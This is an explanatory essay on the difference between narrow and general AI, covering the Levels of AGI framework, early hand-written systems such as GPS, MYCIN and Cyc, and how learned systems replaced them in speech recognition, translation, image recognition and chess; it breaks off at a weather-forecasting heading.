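# Narrow and General AI: Breadth, Difficulty and the Shift from Hand-Written to Learned Systems

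## What do "narrow" and "general" mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems differ in how well they do a task and in how many kinds of task they can do. A narrow system does one task or a small family of tasks, such as playing chess or filtering spam. A general system can do many different kinds of task, including some that nobody built or trained it for. For most of the field's history, nearly every working AI system was narrow. The best-known systems of 2026 are far broader. They are built on large language models, which are programs trained to predict the next word of a text.

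Narrow and general AI differ in degree. LessWrong's *Narrow AI*, a 2023 entry in the wiki of an online forum about reasoning and AI, puts language models somewhere between the two. Text is a large domain, so a system that handles it is fairly general, though less general than a person, at least in 2023.

### The basic terms

A *task* is a piece of work with some way of telling whether it went well, such as choosing a move in a chess position. *Difficulty* is how hard a task is, and researchers usually judge that by people: how few can do it, or how long it takes those who can. Proving a new theorem is harder than adding up a restaurant bill. *Breadth*, or generality, is how many different kinds of task a system does competently. A program that plays mediocre chess and also translates Finnish has more breadth than one that plays brilliant chess and does nothing else. (What counts as one "kind"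 of task is partly convention. Chess openings and chess endgames could be two.)

A *hand-written system* is a program for which people wrote out the rules, features or knowledge of the task. One example is Stockfish, the chess program that won the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how Stockfish evaluated a position. Its programmers chose features such as pawn structure and king safety. The program multiplied each feature by a weight and added up the results, so the value of a position *s* was *v* = φ(*s*) · *w*, where φ(*s*) is the features and *w* is the weights. The weights came partly from automatic tuning, so Stockfish also involved a little learning.

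A *learned system* gets most of its behaviour from parameters, which are numbers in the program that a computer adjusts using data or experience. Silver and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind built AlphaZero with a neural network instead of a feature list like Stockfish's, and they gave it no information about pawn structure. The network, (*p*, *v*) = *f*(*s*), takes a position *s* and outputs a probability for each possible move, *p*, and an estimate of how the game will end, *v*.

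*Training* means adjusting the parameters. AlphaZero trained by playing games against itself. *Generalisation* means doing well on cases that were not in the training. A network trained on images of handwritten digits generalises if it can also read digits by a writer whose handwriting was not in those images. People also use the word for something much stronger, success at a whole kind of task that was absent from training, and it is easy to shift from the weaker sense to the stronger one without noticing.

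### Breadth is not difficulty

Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a *Scientific American* article of September 2026, argues that a system's level of ability and its generality are independent, using calculators and early language models as examples. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, because it multiplies ten-digit numbers faster and more reliably than anyone alive and cannot do anything else. The first large language models were "barely articulate" and wrote rambling prose full of mistakes, but they were general because they could write about almost any subject.

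This was not obvious when the hard task people had in mind was chess. A person who plays chess well plans ahead, weighs risks and learns from defeats, and can also cook a meal and follow a joke, all with the same brain. Among people, skill at a hard intellectual task is decent evidence of a general capacity for thought, so it was natural to expect a machine that could beat a grandmaster to have that capacity too.

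The expectation failed because a machine can play chess using methods that are no use for anything else. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that defeated the human world champion in 1997, combined a hand-made method of evaluating positions with a very fast search through moves and replies. Its successors work the same way. Stockfish examined 70 million positions a second in the matches that Silver and colleagues ran. Silver and colleagues add that such programs are so closely tuned to chess that adapting them to another problem takes significant human effort.

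The roboticist Hans Moravec had described the general pattern in 1988. He observed that it is fairly easy to bring a computer to adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but very hard to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. The usual explanation of this pattern, known as Moravec's paradox, is that seeing and walking feel effortless because they evolved over millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent and feels like work. How hard a task feels to a person is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to mechanise.

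The definition of difficulty given above is limited because it measures difficulty *for people*. A system that does something very few people can do ranks high on that scale, even though it may use a simple method.

### The "Levels of AGI" grid

"Levels of AGI", a Google DeepMind paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), is the most widely used attempt to separate the two dimensions. It describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. Morris and colleagues reviewed nine existing definitions and found that some left out performance. For example, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had argued that the language models of 2023 were already AGI because they could address so many subjects. Morris and colleagues replied that breadth is not enough if the answers are unreliable.

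Their grid therefore has two axes. Performance is how a system compares with people at a given task. Generality is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a given standard of performance. The rows run as follows:

- Level 0, No AI.
- Level 1, Emerging: equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better.
- Level 2, Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults.
- Level 3, Expert: at least the 90th percentile.
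- Level 4, Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso"): at least the 99th percentile.
- Level 5, Superhuman: better than every human.

"Skilled" in these definitions refers to adults who have the relevant skill. For English writing, the comparison is with adults who are literate and fluent in English, which is a much higher bar than the population at large. The two columns are "Narrow", which means a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and "General", which means a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. A system reaches a level in the General column if it performs at that level on most tasks, and it may do better on some.

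Here are five systems on the grid. Morris and colleagues placed the top three, and the other two placements are inferred from their definitions.

| System | Level | Column |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pocket calculator | 0, No AI | Narrow |
| Deep Blue (1997) | 4, Exceptional | Narrow |
| AlphaZero (2017) | 5, Superhuman | Narrow |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 1, Emerging | General |
| A frontier model of late 2026 | 2, Competent, or 3, Expert | General |

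Morris and colleagues call their own placements approximate, and nearly all of these are open to dispute.

The calculator's placement is the oddest. The framework's leading principle is to judge a system by what it can do, not how it does it. A calculator outperforms every human at arithmetic, so by that principle it belongs on Level 5. It is on Level 0 only because it isn't classed as AI. Performance determines every level except Level 0, which depends on what kind of system it is.

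Morris and colleagues put Deep Blue on Level 4, which looks a level too low, since Silver and colleagues describe the line of chess programs that includes it as having reached a superhuman level. Morris and colleagues also put AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, on Level 4, but *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024), which borrows their scale, rates it superhuman at Go and not competent at anything else. The right rating depends on whether winning a match against the best human counts as outperforming 100% of humans, which the definition doesn't settle.

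AlphaZero's level is well supported, because the chess program it defeated was already stronger than any human player. Its column is right only if "AlphaZero" means a trained network rather than the method that produced it, a distinction discussed below.

The grid does not include GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, but it places its better successor, ChatGPT, at Level 1, "Emerging AGI". In September 2023 Morris and colleagues judged that the leading language models were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics. GPT-3 can hardly rank higher than ChatGPT, and it may well rank lower, since it is doubtful that it matched even an unskilled person on most tasks. In that case the grid has no good place for it, because the only cell below Emerging AGI is "General Non-AI", whose example is Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where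 people do small jobs online.

A frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) is the hardest to place on the grid. One example is OpenAI's Astra, released on September 3, 2026 with the suggestion that AGI might have arrived or be close. It seems safe to say that such a model matches the median skilled adult on most work that comes as text or code, so Level 2 is a reasonable minimum. Musser quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who finds that Astra only does what he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. But a model could fall short of one accomplished researcher and still reach the 90th percentile. Another researcher, Joscha Bach, objects in the same article that a truly intelligent system would not have to take in the entire internet first. He is objecting to how the system learned, which the grid does not consider.

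Placing a system on the grid is uncertain mainly because AI abilities are uneven. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls the frontier of AI ability "jagged", excellent on some tasks and poor on others, and concludes that there is no clear finish line for AGI. This unevenness affects the grid because a system's level depends on how well it does on "most" tasks. Suppose a system is Expert on 60% of tasks, Competent on 30% and Emerging on 10%. If "most" means more than half, the system is an Expert AGI. If it means 90%, the system is a Competent AGI, and if it means 95%, an Emerging one. Morris and colleagues hesitate to name a percentage, though they expect it to be very high but short of 100%. They also don't fix the set of tasks. Anyone who rates a current model as Level 3 must therefore choose at least a threshold for "most" and a set of tasks.

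According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticize the grid's columns for making generality a binary property. Their own paper, *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), instead proposes a series of generality levels based on how many task domains an agent masters. At one of the upper levels, the agent can operate across the majority of human cognitive domains. Their criticism is fair for questions about breadth. The grid classes both a program that plays only shogi and a program that translates between fifty languages as narrow, without recording that the second is broader. However, Morris and colleagues define generality as a range of tasks, which does allow degrees, even though their table has only two columns. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares several ways of defining AGI, credits the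 scheme with treating generality as an explicit axis but finds the link between percentiles and levels underspecified.

### The method, the model and the model with its tools

People use "general" to describe three things. The first is a learning method, meaning a training procedure that works on many tasks. The second is a single trained model that does many tasks without retraining for each. The third is a model together with its tools and its harness, the software that feeds the model inputs, keeps its memory and runs the tools.

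AlphaZero shows that a method can be more general than the models it produces. Silver and colleagues used the same algorithm, network architecture and settings for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, except that they scaled the random noise that made the program explore new moves to the number of legal moves in each game. But they trained a separate network for each game, starting each time from random parameters. The chess network takes in a chessboard, encoded according to the rules of chess, and outputs probabilities for chess moves, so it cannot take a Go position as input. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, says that a trained shogi network cannot play Go well, and describes the method's generality as real but limited to three games.

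So the method was general, at least across board games, but each model was as narrow as Deep Blue. O'Reilly's *What is Artificial Intelligence?* drew this distinction before AlphaZero, when AlphaGo was new. It remarked that AlphaGo's software could not master chess but that the same general approach probably could. In practice, an engineer using a general method must run the training again for each new task, whereas the user of a general model can just ask it to do the task.

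Language models are the reverse case, because their basic training consists of one narrow task, predicting the next word, yet a single set of parameters then serves for translation, arithmetic, programming and much else. In Musser's article, Agüera y Arcas calls the range of possible requests "open-ended".

Tools also change what a system can do. A language model that is bad at long multiplication can call a calculator, and the combination then multiplies perfectly although no parameter in the model has changed. Ratings often apply to such combinations. *Keep the Future Human* (2023, since revised), an essay by Anthony Aguirre, gives "a tooled and scaffolded" o3 as a possible example of expert-level general AI. This rates OpenAI's o3 model together with its tools and scaffolding (another word for a harness), not o3 alone.

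The conditions in which a model is used can also limit its performance. Morris and colleagues rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert in principle but perhaps only Competent in use, because most people could not write the prompts that brought out its best work. They also ask whether the people an AI is compared with should have tools as well. For self-driving cars they lean towards yes, since the realistic alternative is a driver with modern safety aids.

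### Where the terms came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in a 1997 paper on future warfare, *Nanotechnology and International Security*, by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can replace human intelligence in essentially any industrial or military operation. He added that they need not be conscious.

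The phrase did not catch on until other people reinvented it. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book with the working title "Real AI", which he thought too controversial. He asked friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". (Morris and colleagues date this to 2001.) Goertzel heard of Gubrud's paper only some years later. According to CXOToday's *DeepMind Defines Artificial General Intelligence*, Legg thought of AGI at the time as the name of a field of study, meant to distinguish it from existing AI such as Deep Blue, and saw no need for a detailed definition.

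The term "narrow AI" was also in use by then. Goertzel remembers the futurist Ray Kurzweil contrasting it with "strong AI". The natural opposite of "strong" is "weak", but Goertzel thought that word needlessly insulting to the people who had built systems like Deep Blue, which was strong at chess.

He had a better reason to avoid "strong AI", which was that philosophers already used the term for something else. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) used "weak AI" for the view that computers are a powerful tool for studying the mind, and "strong AI" for the view that a suitably programmed computer "really is a mind" and literally understands things. He argued against the strong view with a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows rules, written in English, for matching Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols. The man's answers to written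 questions could pass for a native speaker's, but he understands none of them. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough by itself for understanding.

Whether a claim counts as strong AI does not depend on the program's breadth. Searle's main example, a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale, answered questions about simple stories, such as one about a man who orders a hamburger in a restaurant. The program was very narrow, but the claim that it understood the stories was still a strong-AI claim. Searle answered that it understood nothing, just like his adding machine, and his argument would apply equally to a program that could do every job a person can.

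## Why did hand-written systems stay narrow?

Some of the best-known early hand-written AI systems were meant to be broad, while others gave up breadth on purpose to gain skill. Both kinds ran into much the same problem. The general part of the program was fairly small, and it was useless without a large amount of specific knowledge, which people had to write down.

### The General Problem Solver

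The General Problem Solver (GPS), a program of the late 1950s, grew out of the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems using tricks specific to logic. *A General Problem-Solving Program for a Computer* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1959) describes how GPS separated the method of solving problems from their subject.

GPS works on *objects* and on *operators*, which turn one object into another. In chess, the objects are positions and the operators are legal moves. In means-ends analysis, its main method, the program compares the current object with the desired one, picks out a difference, and looks for an operator that reduces differences of that kind. If the operator can't be applied yet, making it applicable becomes a new goal, and the program repeats the process for that goal. Newell and colleagues give the example of a parent taking a child to nursery school. The difference is distance, which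 a car can change. The car needs a new battery, so getting one becomes a new goal. A repair shop has batteries, and the parent can reach the shop by telephone.

In a small problem from their paper, GPS has to turn *R* ∧ (¬*P* → *Q*) into (*Q* ∨ *P*) ∧ *R*. In this modern notation, ∧ is "and", ∨ is "or", ¬ is "not" and → is "if … then".

1. GPS compares the two expressions and finds a difference of position, because *R* is on the left in one and on the right in the other. A table lists a rule that swaps the two sides of an "and". GPS applies it and gets (¬*P* → *Q*) ∧ *R*.
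2. It compares again. The left part now has an arrow where the target has an "or". The first rule in the table for this difference works only on expressions that already contain an "or", so using it would mean solving the same difficulty first. GPS rejects that goal and tries the next rule, which rewrites "if *A* then *B*" as "not *A*, or *B*". The two negations cancel, leaving (*P* ∨ *Q*) ∧ *R*.
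3. *P* and *Q* are in the wrong order. GPS applies the swapping rule to the left part and gets (*Q* ∨ *P*) ∧ *R*, which is the target.

That took 16 goals and subgoals. People first had to define what counts as an expression, twelve rules for rewriting expressions, six kinds of difference, a table connecting rules to differences, and a ranking of the differences by importance. (Newell and colleagues thought a program could work out the table on its own.) They wrote another set of definitions for trigonometry, which the same method used to prove that (tan *x* + cot *x*) sin *x* cos *x* = 1.

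Newell and colleagues called GPS general because its method carried over from one subject to another. But logic and trigonometry are unusually easy subjects, since their rules fit on a page. They hoped that GPS might also manage everyday common-sense thinking, such as planning the trip to nursery school. That would require a list of the differences that matter in daily life and the things that reduce them, and nobody had one.

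In *Generality in Artificial Intelligence*, a 1986 reworking of his 1971 Turing Award lecture, John McCarthy credits the General Problem Solver (GPS) as the first system to separate goals and subgoals from the subject matter, but judges it unsuccessful as a general problem solver. He argues that problems in general do not take the form of turning one expression into another, and that most of the knowledge people use to solve them does not fit into rules for transforming expressions.

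With GPS, a person also chose the objects and operators, and in doing so did some of the thinking before the program started. Amarel, in *On Representations of Problems of Reasoning about Actions*, studied how the formulation of a problem affects how efficiently a program can solve it. He wanted procedures that would choose a good formulation automatically.

### Expert systems

Because a program could fail for lack of knowledge, many later builders chose domains small enough that they could write down all the relevant knowledge. These programs are called *expert systems*. DENDRAL, which a Stanford group began in 1965, inferred the structure of organic molecules using data from a mass spectrometer, an instrument that breaks molecules up and weighs the pieces. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, recommended antibiotics for serious infections.

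Shortliffe, in *Details of the Consultation System*, describes MYCIN as it stood in 1975, with 200 rules. One of them, Rule 37, amounts to this:

- **If** nobody has identified the organism for certain, and it is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped and aerobic,
- **then** conclude, with certainty 0.8, that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria.

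The 0.8 is a "certainty factor", on a scale from −1 to +1. MYCIN worked backwards from its goal. To identify an organism, it looked up the rules that drew conclusions about identity and checked their conditions, which could require checking further rules. When it needed facts about the patient, it prompted the physician for them.

MYCIN worked very well within its domain. Yu, Fagan and colleagues tested it on ten difficult cases of meningitis, in a study first published in 1979 and described in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*. They collected ten prescriptions for each case: one from MYCIN, one from the doctors who had treated the patient, and the rest from seven Stanford physicians and a medical student. Eight outside specialists then rated all the prescriptions without knowing that a computer had written any of them. They found 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with an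 average of 55.5% for five Stanford faculty specialists and 30% for the student.

MYCIN got 52 favourable ratings out of 80, and the best faculty member got 50. This is good evidence that MYCIN was about as good as the specialists, and weaker evidence that it was better. Yu and colleagues name the small number of cases as the study's main limitation. Still, MYCIN had used a few hundred rules to match specialists at a task that takes people years to learn.

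MYCIN, like Deep Blue, lacked breadth. To extend it from blood infections to meningitis, the team had to add knowledge about meningitis. By 1978 the program had almost 500 rules, none of which applied to a problem such as a broken leg. McCarthy notes that in most such systems new rules could come only from a programmer or "knowledge engineer", never from the system's own activity. An engineer had to question an expert, turn the answers into rules, test the rules on cases, and return to the expert when the rules gave bad advice. Researchers called this the *knowledge acquisition bottleneck*. The work was slow, and it was made harder because experts often can't say how they reach a judgement.

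Engineers could reuse the software that applied the rules by removing the medical knowledge and selling the rest as a "shell" for other subjects. But a shell could do nothing until someone had interviewed experts in the new subject.

Expert systems were also brittle, meaning their performance collapsed when a case went beyond what the rules covered. MYCIN described a case with 65 clinical parameters, such as the patient's age or the shape of an organism. Shortliffe calls it "a dubious assumption" that these included everything clinically relevant. If a physician noticed something important that was not among the 65, there was no way to enter it, and MYCIN could not detect the omission.

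McCarthy's example of these limits is MYCIN, which could infer which bacterium was making a patient ill but could not express in its rule language that bacteria are organisms that grow inside the body. A program of this type also could not work out why canning preserves food. Suppose "sterile" means that no bacteria can get into a container and none inside it are alive. A person sees at once that heating a sealed can will sterilise it. A rule system like MYCIN could apply the definition only by naming particular bacteria one at a time, and nobody can list the bacteria in a can.

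### Exceptions without end

McCarthy planned to write common sense down in logic, as general facts that any program could consult. This is attractive because one fact can serve many purposes. If a database contains the fact that colliding objects make a noise, a program can use it to make a noise, avoid making one, or explain why there wasn't one.

The plan ran into trouble with sentences as simple as "birds can fly". Penguins can't, and neither can dead birds. A careful author can add both exceptions, but McCarthy gives another, a bird with its feet encased in concrete, and anyone can keep inventing such cases indefinitely. He calls this the *qualification problem*.

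The related *frame problem* is how to represent what an action leaves unchanged. A person who moves a red block assumes it is still red afterwards, but a program reasoning in logic needs a statement or rule from which to derive that. With 10 kinds of action and 20 features of the world, programmers may have to write up to 200 statements about which actions leave which features unchanged. Each new action or feature adds more, so the descriptions of existing actions may have to be extended whenever a feature is added.

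Logicians found a partial remedy in the late 1970s. A program can assume that a bird flies unless something is abnormal, and that nothing is abnormal unless the known facts imply it. McCarthy considered this a real advance because people can add exceptions later without rewriting the original rule. But someone still has to add them, and he reports that whenever he settled on a set of axioms, he could think of situations where they did not apply. He concludes that "there simply isn't a most general context". Even "the book is on the table" depends on context, such as whether a sheet of paper may lie between the two, or what "on" means in a spacecraft.

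A draft of McCarthy's lecture, *Generality in Artificial Intelligence* (1971), described the problem of creating an AI that could tackle any problem a human can as "far from solved". Fifteen years later, he found it almost as unsolved as ever. He mentioned people who thought that knowledge might consist only of examples, applied more widely by analogy and similarity, and wished them luck in working out how.

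### Cyc

Douglas Lenat thought the answer was to write down far more. In WIRED's interview *CYC-O* (1994), he recalled noticing in about 1983 that nearly every part of AI was hitting "the same brick wall", a lack of common sense. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to enter that common sense by hand. Lenat (1995) compares it to an expert system whose domain is all everyday objects and actions. His sample entries include the facts that you have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter but half a table is not a table. Books rarely state such things because writers assume readers already know them.

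Lenat expected people to enter knowledge by hand only at first. He predicted that once Cyc knew enough, it would begin to learn for itself by reading texts and carrying out scientific experiments, according to a passage from Yuxi Liu's history of the project reproduced in *Obituary for Cyc* (2025). That never happened. Liu's *Cyc* puts the total at 30 million rules, $200 million and 2,000 person-years over 40 years. The rules cost only about $7 each, but Liu finds no evidence that they produced general intelligence.

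The company that Lenat founded to develop Cyc now concentrates on specialised products. The company description *Cycorp Company* lists mainly decision support for hospital operations and supply chains. Such uses took further work by hand. Another firm, Lucid, used Cyc to find patients for clinical studies at the Cleveland Clinic. That job involved adding new information to the knowledge base and building a new interface, according to MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016).

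Cyc has its defenders. Ramanathan Guha, who worked on it in its early years, credits it in Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* with techniques for representing context and reasoning at scale that have affected most people's lives. Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, doesn't expect anyone to replace language models with Cyc, but he argues that researchers still have to get machines to represent common sense and reason about it. The economist Robin Hanson holds that broad ability needs a great many separate components, and if he is right, a huge collection of rules was at least reasonable to try.

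Lenat asked in 1995 how far anyone would get with something simpler that lacked Cyc's common sense, and said that experience would settle the question. Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025), in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, consider it still open. They are sympathetic to Cyc, since they want to build a new store of verified knowledge. Yet they credit neural networks, automated agents and simpler databases of facts with much of the progress on tasks that were supposed to need Cyc, including machine translation and speech understanding. On those tasks, at least, simpler systems seem to have got very far. It is harder to say what Cyc itself could do, because its owners let outsiders see only a small fraction of it.

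### Hand-written tools that are broad

Some hand-written programs work across many subjects. A sorting routine can order surnames, prices or earthquakes, given a rule for comparing two items. Similarly, given examples with inputs *xᵢ* and outcomes *yᵢ*, linear regression finds the weights *w* that minimise Σ(*yᵢ* − *xᵢ* · *w*)², whether the outcomes are house prices or wheat harvests.

These examples are weaker evidence of breadth than they seem. Sorting applies to many kinds of data, but it is a single operation. Regression is a general *learning method*, but each formula it produces is narrow, so weights fitted to house prices don't help with predictions about wheat.

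Solvers are a much better counterexample. In *Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence*, Geffner (2018) describes how AI research shifted after the 1980s from programs for loosely defined problems to two kinds of program with an exact mathematical task, which is to compute a function *f* that maps an input *x* to an output *f*(*x*). A *learner* derives *f* from data or experience, and afterwards answers quickly. A *solver* needs no training and works out *f*(*x*) by reasoning or search from *x*, a description of one problem. A logic solver accepts any formula of the right type and determines whether some assignment of true and false to its variables makes it true. A planner accepts any starting state, set of actions and goal, and looks for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal.

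GPS relied on its users to rank the differences for each subject, but many modern planners work out their own guidance from the problem description. They do this by solving an easier version of the problem in which actions add facts and never remove them, so a robot that moves from the hall to the kitchen counts as being in both places. This version is quick to solve, and the length of its solution estimates how far away the real goal is. The same procedure works for robots, deliveries or stacks of blocks.

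Geffner also compares a planner with a learner on Atari video games. The planner, IW(1), explores possible moves and discards any situation that contains nothing new. It played about as well as DQN, a neural network that needed a great deal of training, and it played without any training, though it had to think for around half a second per move. On this evidence he calls solvers general in a way that learners are not, because a learner needs experience of related problems. (He was writing before large language models.)

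However, a solver can start only when the problem is already in its language. Suppose a school has to hold a maths exam and a physics exam, one in the morning and one in the afternoon, and the physics teacher is away in the morning. Let *m* mean "maths is in the morning" and *p* mean "physics is in the morning". The formula is

(*m* ∨ *p*) ∧ (¬*m* ∨ ¬*p*) ∧ ¬*p*

and a solver returns *m* true and *p* false. It would return the same answer if the hall were closed all morning and nobody had written that down. The solver has no information about schools beyond the formula, so a person has to decide which facts matter, which is where McCarthy's endless exceptions come back in. A language model can now often do this translation, but then a learned system is supplying much of the breadth.

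IW(1) had an easier task than the school because the Atari emulator served as its description of the problem, and the planner could try out moves there before making them. Most real-world problems have no such emulator. Geffner proposed having programs learn their models from experience, which he listed among the open challenges of 2018, along with learning which variables a model should contain.

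## Where did learned systems replace hand-written ones?

In most fields, engineers replaced the hand-written parts of AI systems one at a time with learned ones, sometimes decades apart. Almost all parts of speech recognition and translation systems are now learned, while chess and weather forecasting systems still rely heavily on hand-written code.

### Speech recognition

In 1971 a study group under Allen Newell, one of the creators of GPS, recommended giving speech recognisers many more sources of knowledge. The group discussed six levels of knowledge, from raw acoustics up to sentences and their meaning (Huang, Baker and Reddy, 2014, *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*). The Hearsay system at Carnegie Mellon University had a separate module for each area of expertise, and the modules exchanged information. Its first version, in 1972, dealt with chess because the game's vocabulary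 and syntax are well defined (Computer History Museum, *Audrey, Alexa, Hal, and More*).

Two years later, James and Janet Baker's DRAGON system replaced the separate experts with a single statistical model. A *hidden Markov model* treats speech as the audible output of a chain of hidden states, such as the successive parts of a vowel. Each state has some probability of leading to each other state and some probability of producing each kind of sound, and a program estimates these probabilities from recordings. Given a stretch of sound *X*, the recogniser looks for the word sequence *W* that maximises

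*P*(*X* | *W*) · *P*(*W*).

The first factor is the probability that those words would produce that sound. The second is the probability that someone would say those words, which engineers usually estimated by counting short sequences of words in a large body of text. "I scream" and "ice cream" sound nearly the same, so the first factor is similar for both, but after "a bowl of" the second is higher for "ice cream".

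Linguists objected that no human language has such a simple structure. Huang and colleagues answer that the model is only an approximation and assumes nothing about what language is. The designer can add a separate state for any part of the past that matters for the next word. That answer is reasonable, but it shows how much the designer still had to do. Well into the 2000s, a typical recogniser used a dictionary that spelled out every word in phonemes, the basic sounds of a language, and acoustic features that engineers had modelled partly on the human ear.

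Neural networks also came in stages. Around 2010, researchers used them to replace the component that matched sounds to states, but kept the surrounding Markov model. *Deep Speech* (Hannun, Case and colleagues, 2014) then introduced a network that needed no phoneme dictionary, "nor even the concept of a 'phoneme'". On Switchboard Hub5'00, a standard test of telephone conversations, its word error rate was 16.0%, lower than any earlier published result. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. *Deep Speech 2* (Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues, 2015) applied the same approach to English and Mandarin, and in several cases came close to the accuracy of human transcribers.

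The earlier change, from rules to statistics, is harder to quantify because researchers switched to more difficult tests as their systems improved.

### Machine translation

Translation went through the same stages and for a while used the same equation. In 1954 IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a program that translated about sixty Russian sentences using a vocabulary of 250 words and six rules of grammar. Later commercial systems had enormous dictionaries and thousands of rules, and linguists had to do a lot of new work for each new pair of languages.

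Around 1990, IBM researchers with a background in speech recognition tried treating a French sentence *f* as a garbled version of some English sentence *e*. Their program looked for the *e* that maximises *P*(*f* | *e*) · *P*(*e*). It used no hand-written French grammar and estimated *P*(*f* | *e*) from how often particular words appeared in matching sentences in the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both languages.

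Google Translate started in 2006 with a statistical system of this general kind. Ten years later, Google began replacing it with a neural network that took in the whole sentence and produced the translation. Google reported that the network made 60% fewer errors on average, based on human ratings of simple, isolated sentences. The old system was also learned, so this figure compares two learned systems and excludes any earlier gains from replacing rules with statistics. Hardly any of the linguists' dictionaries and grammars remained after the switch to neural networks.

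### Image recognition

The clearest measurement comes from the 2012 ImageNet competition, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. Each program could make five guesses per image, and an image counted as an error if none was right.

Nearly every entry already involved some learning. The programs usually described each small patch of an image with hand-designed features such as SIFT, which records the direction and strength of the edges in a patch. They then combined these descriptions into one long list of numbers, which a fairly simple learned classifier used to assign the image a category. The runner-up, a team from Tokyo, combined several kinds of hand-designed features.

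Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto gave their network, later known as AlexNet, raw pixel values and let it learn the features as well. In ImageNet's published results, their best entry had an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the Tokyo team. That entry used some extra training images, but another Toronto entry trained only on the supplied ones got 16.4%, so the extra data accounts for about one percentage point of the gap. The best three teams using hand-designed features finished within one percentage point of one another, which may mean that approach had little room left to improve.

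Most computer vision researchers had not expected this. In a prologue to the reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky and his co-authors recall that the field's leading conference had rejected a paper by Yann LeCun and his collaborators on the grounds that it used neural networks and therefore gave no insight into how to design a vision system.

People no longer designed the features, but they still designed AlexNet's network and chose its training examples. Both choices drew on human knowledge, though of a more general sort than SIFT's. The convolutional layers look for the same pattern everywhere in the image and relate each pixel mainly to its neighbours, which suits photographs but would make no sense for the columns of a tax return. The team also enlarged the training set by a factor of 2,048 with shifted and mirrored copies of each image,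 because a mirrored photograph of a cat still shows a cat. Without the copies, the network overfitted badly, meaning that it fitted the training images too closely and did worse on new ones.

### Chess

Deep Blue was an extreme example of hand-written knowledge. Its chips recognised about 8,000 patterns on the board, and people had set most of the values by hand. According to IBM's slides for the Hot Chips conference, the aim was to build in every evaluation term from chess books. One table dealt only with rooks on files, the columns of the board. It accounted for enemy pawns on the file, what guarded its far end, how many rooks stood on it and how close it was to the centre. If a pawn blocked its own side's rook but could capture an enemy pawn, a rule gave the rook about half the value of an open file. Deep Blue's engineers considered that rule critical in the second game of the 1997 match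 against Garry Kasparov.

Stockfish evaluated positions in broadly this way until August 2020, when it adopted NNUE, an "efficiently updatable neural network" that programmers had first developed for shogi. AlphaZero had beaten Stockfish with a learned evaluation almost three years earlier. A chess move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the program recalculates only part of the network after each move, which keeps the search fast.

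Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* reports a test match between the learned evaluation and the hand-written one. In 60,000 fast games, the learned version won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest. It scored 63% of the available points, which corresponds to a lead of about 93 Elo, the usual rating system for chess.

The network had learned from millions of positions, each scored by a moderately deep search, to estimate what a search would find without running one. At first those searches used the hand-written evaluation, so much of the old knowledge entered the network through its training data. The networks in the 2026 releases were instead trained on positions scored by Leela Chess Zero, an engine modelled on AlphaZero.

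For three years, Stockfish kept both its hand-written and learned evaluations. Its developers hoped the hand-written one might lead to new inputs for the network or improvements to the search, but it led to neither. By 2023, the program used it only for positions where one side was far ahead in material. Deleting it that year removed roughly a quarter of the program's code and lowered its rating by about 2 Elo points, according to the note reproduced in NextChessMove's *Remove classical evaluation*. The hand-written evaluation is about 250 Elo points weaker than the learned one, according to Stockfish's documentation, quoted in *SF wiki exploration*.

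Some human chess knowledge has come back since then. In version 18, the Stockfish developers added inputs to the network that mark which pieces are under threat. In version 19, they removed some of these as redundant and added inputs for pairs of pawns. Each release was more than 40 Elo points stronger than the one before, though both contained other improvements. Training determines how much these human-chosen inputs count.

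Stockfish is a hybrid: its evaluation is now entirely a neural network, but its search is still hand-written. The search uses alpha-beta pruning, which stops examining a move once it finds a reply that makes the move worse than one already available. Programmers have also added and tested many refinements to the search over the years.

### Weather forecasting

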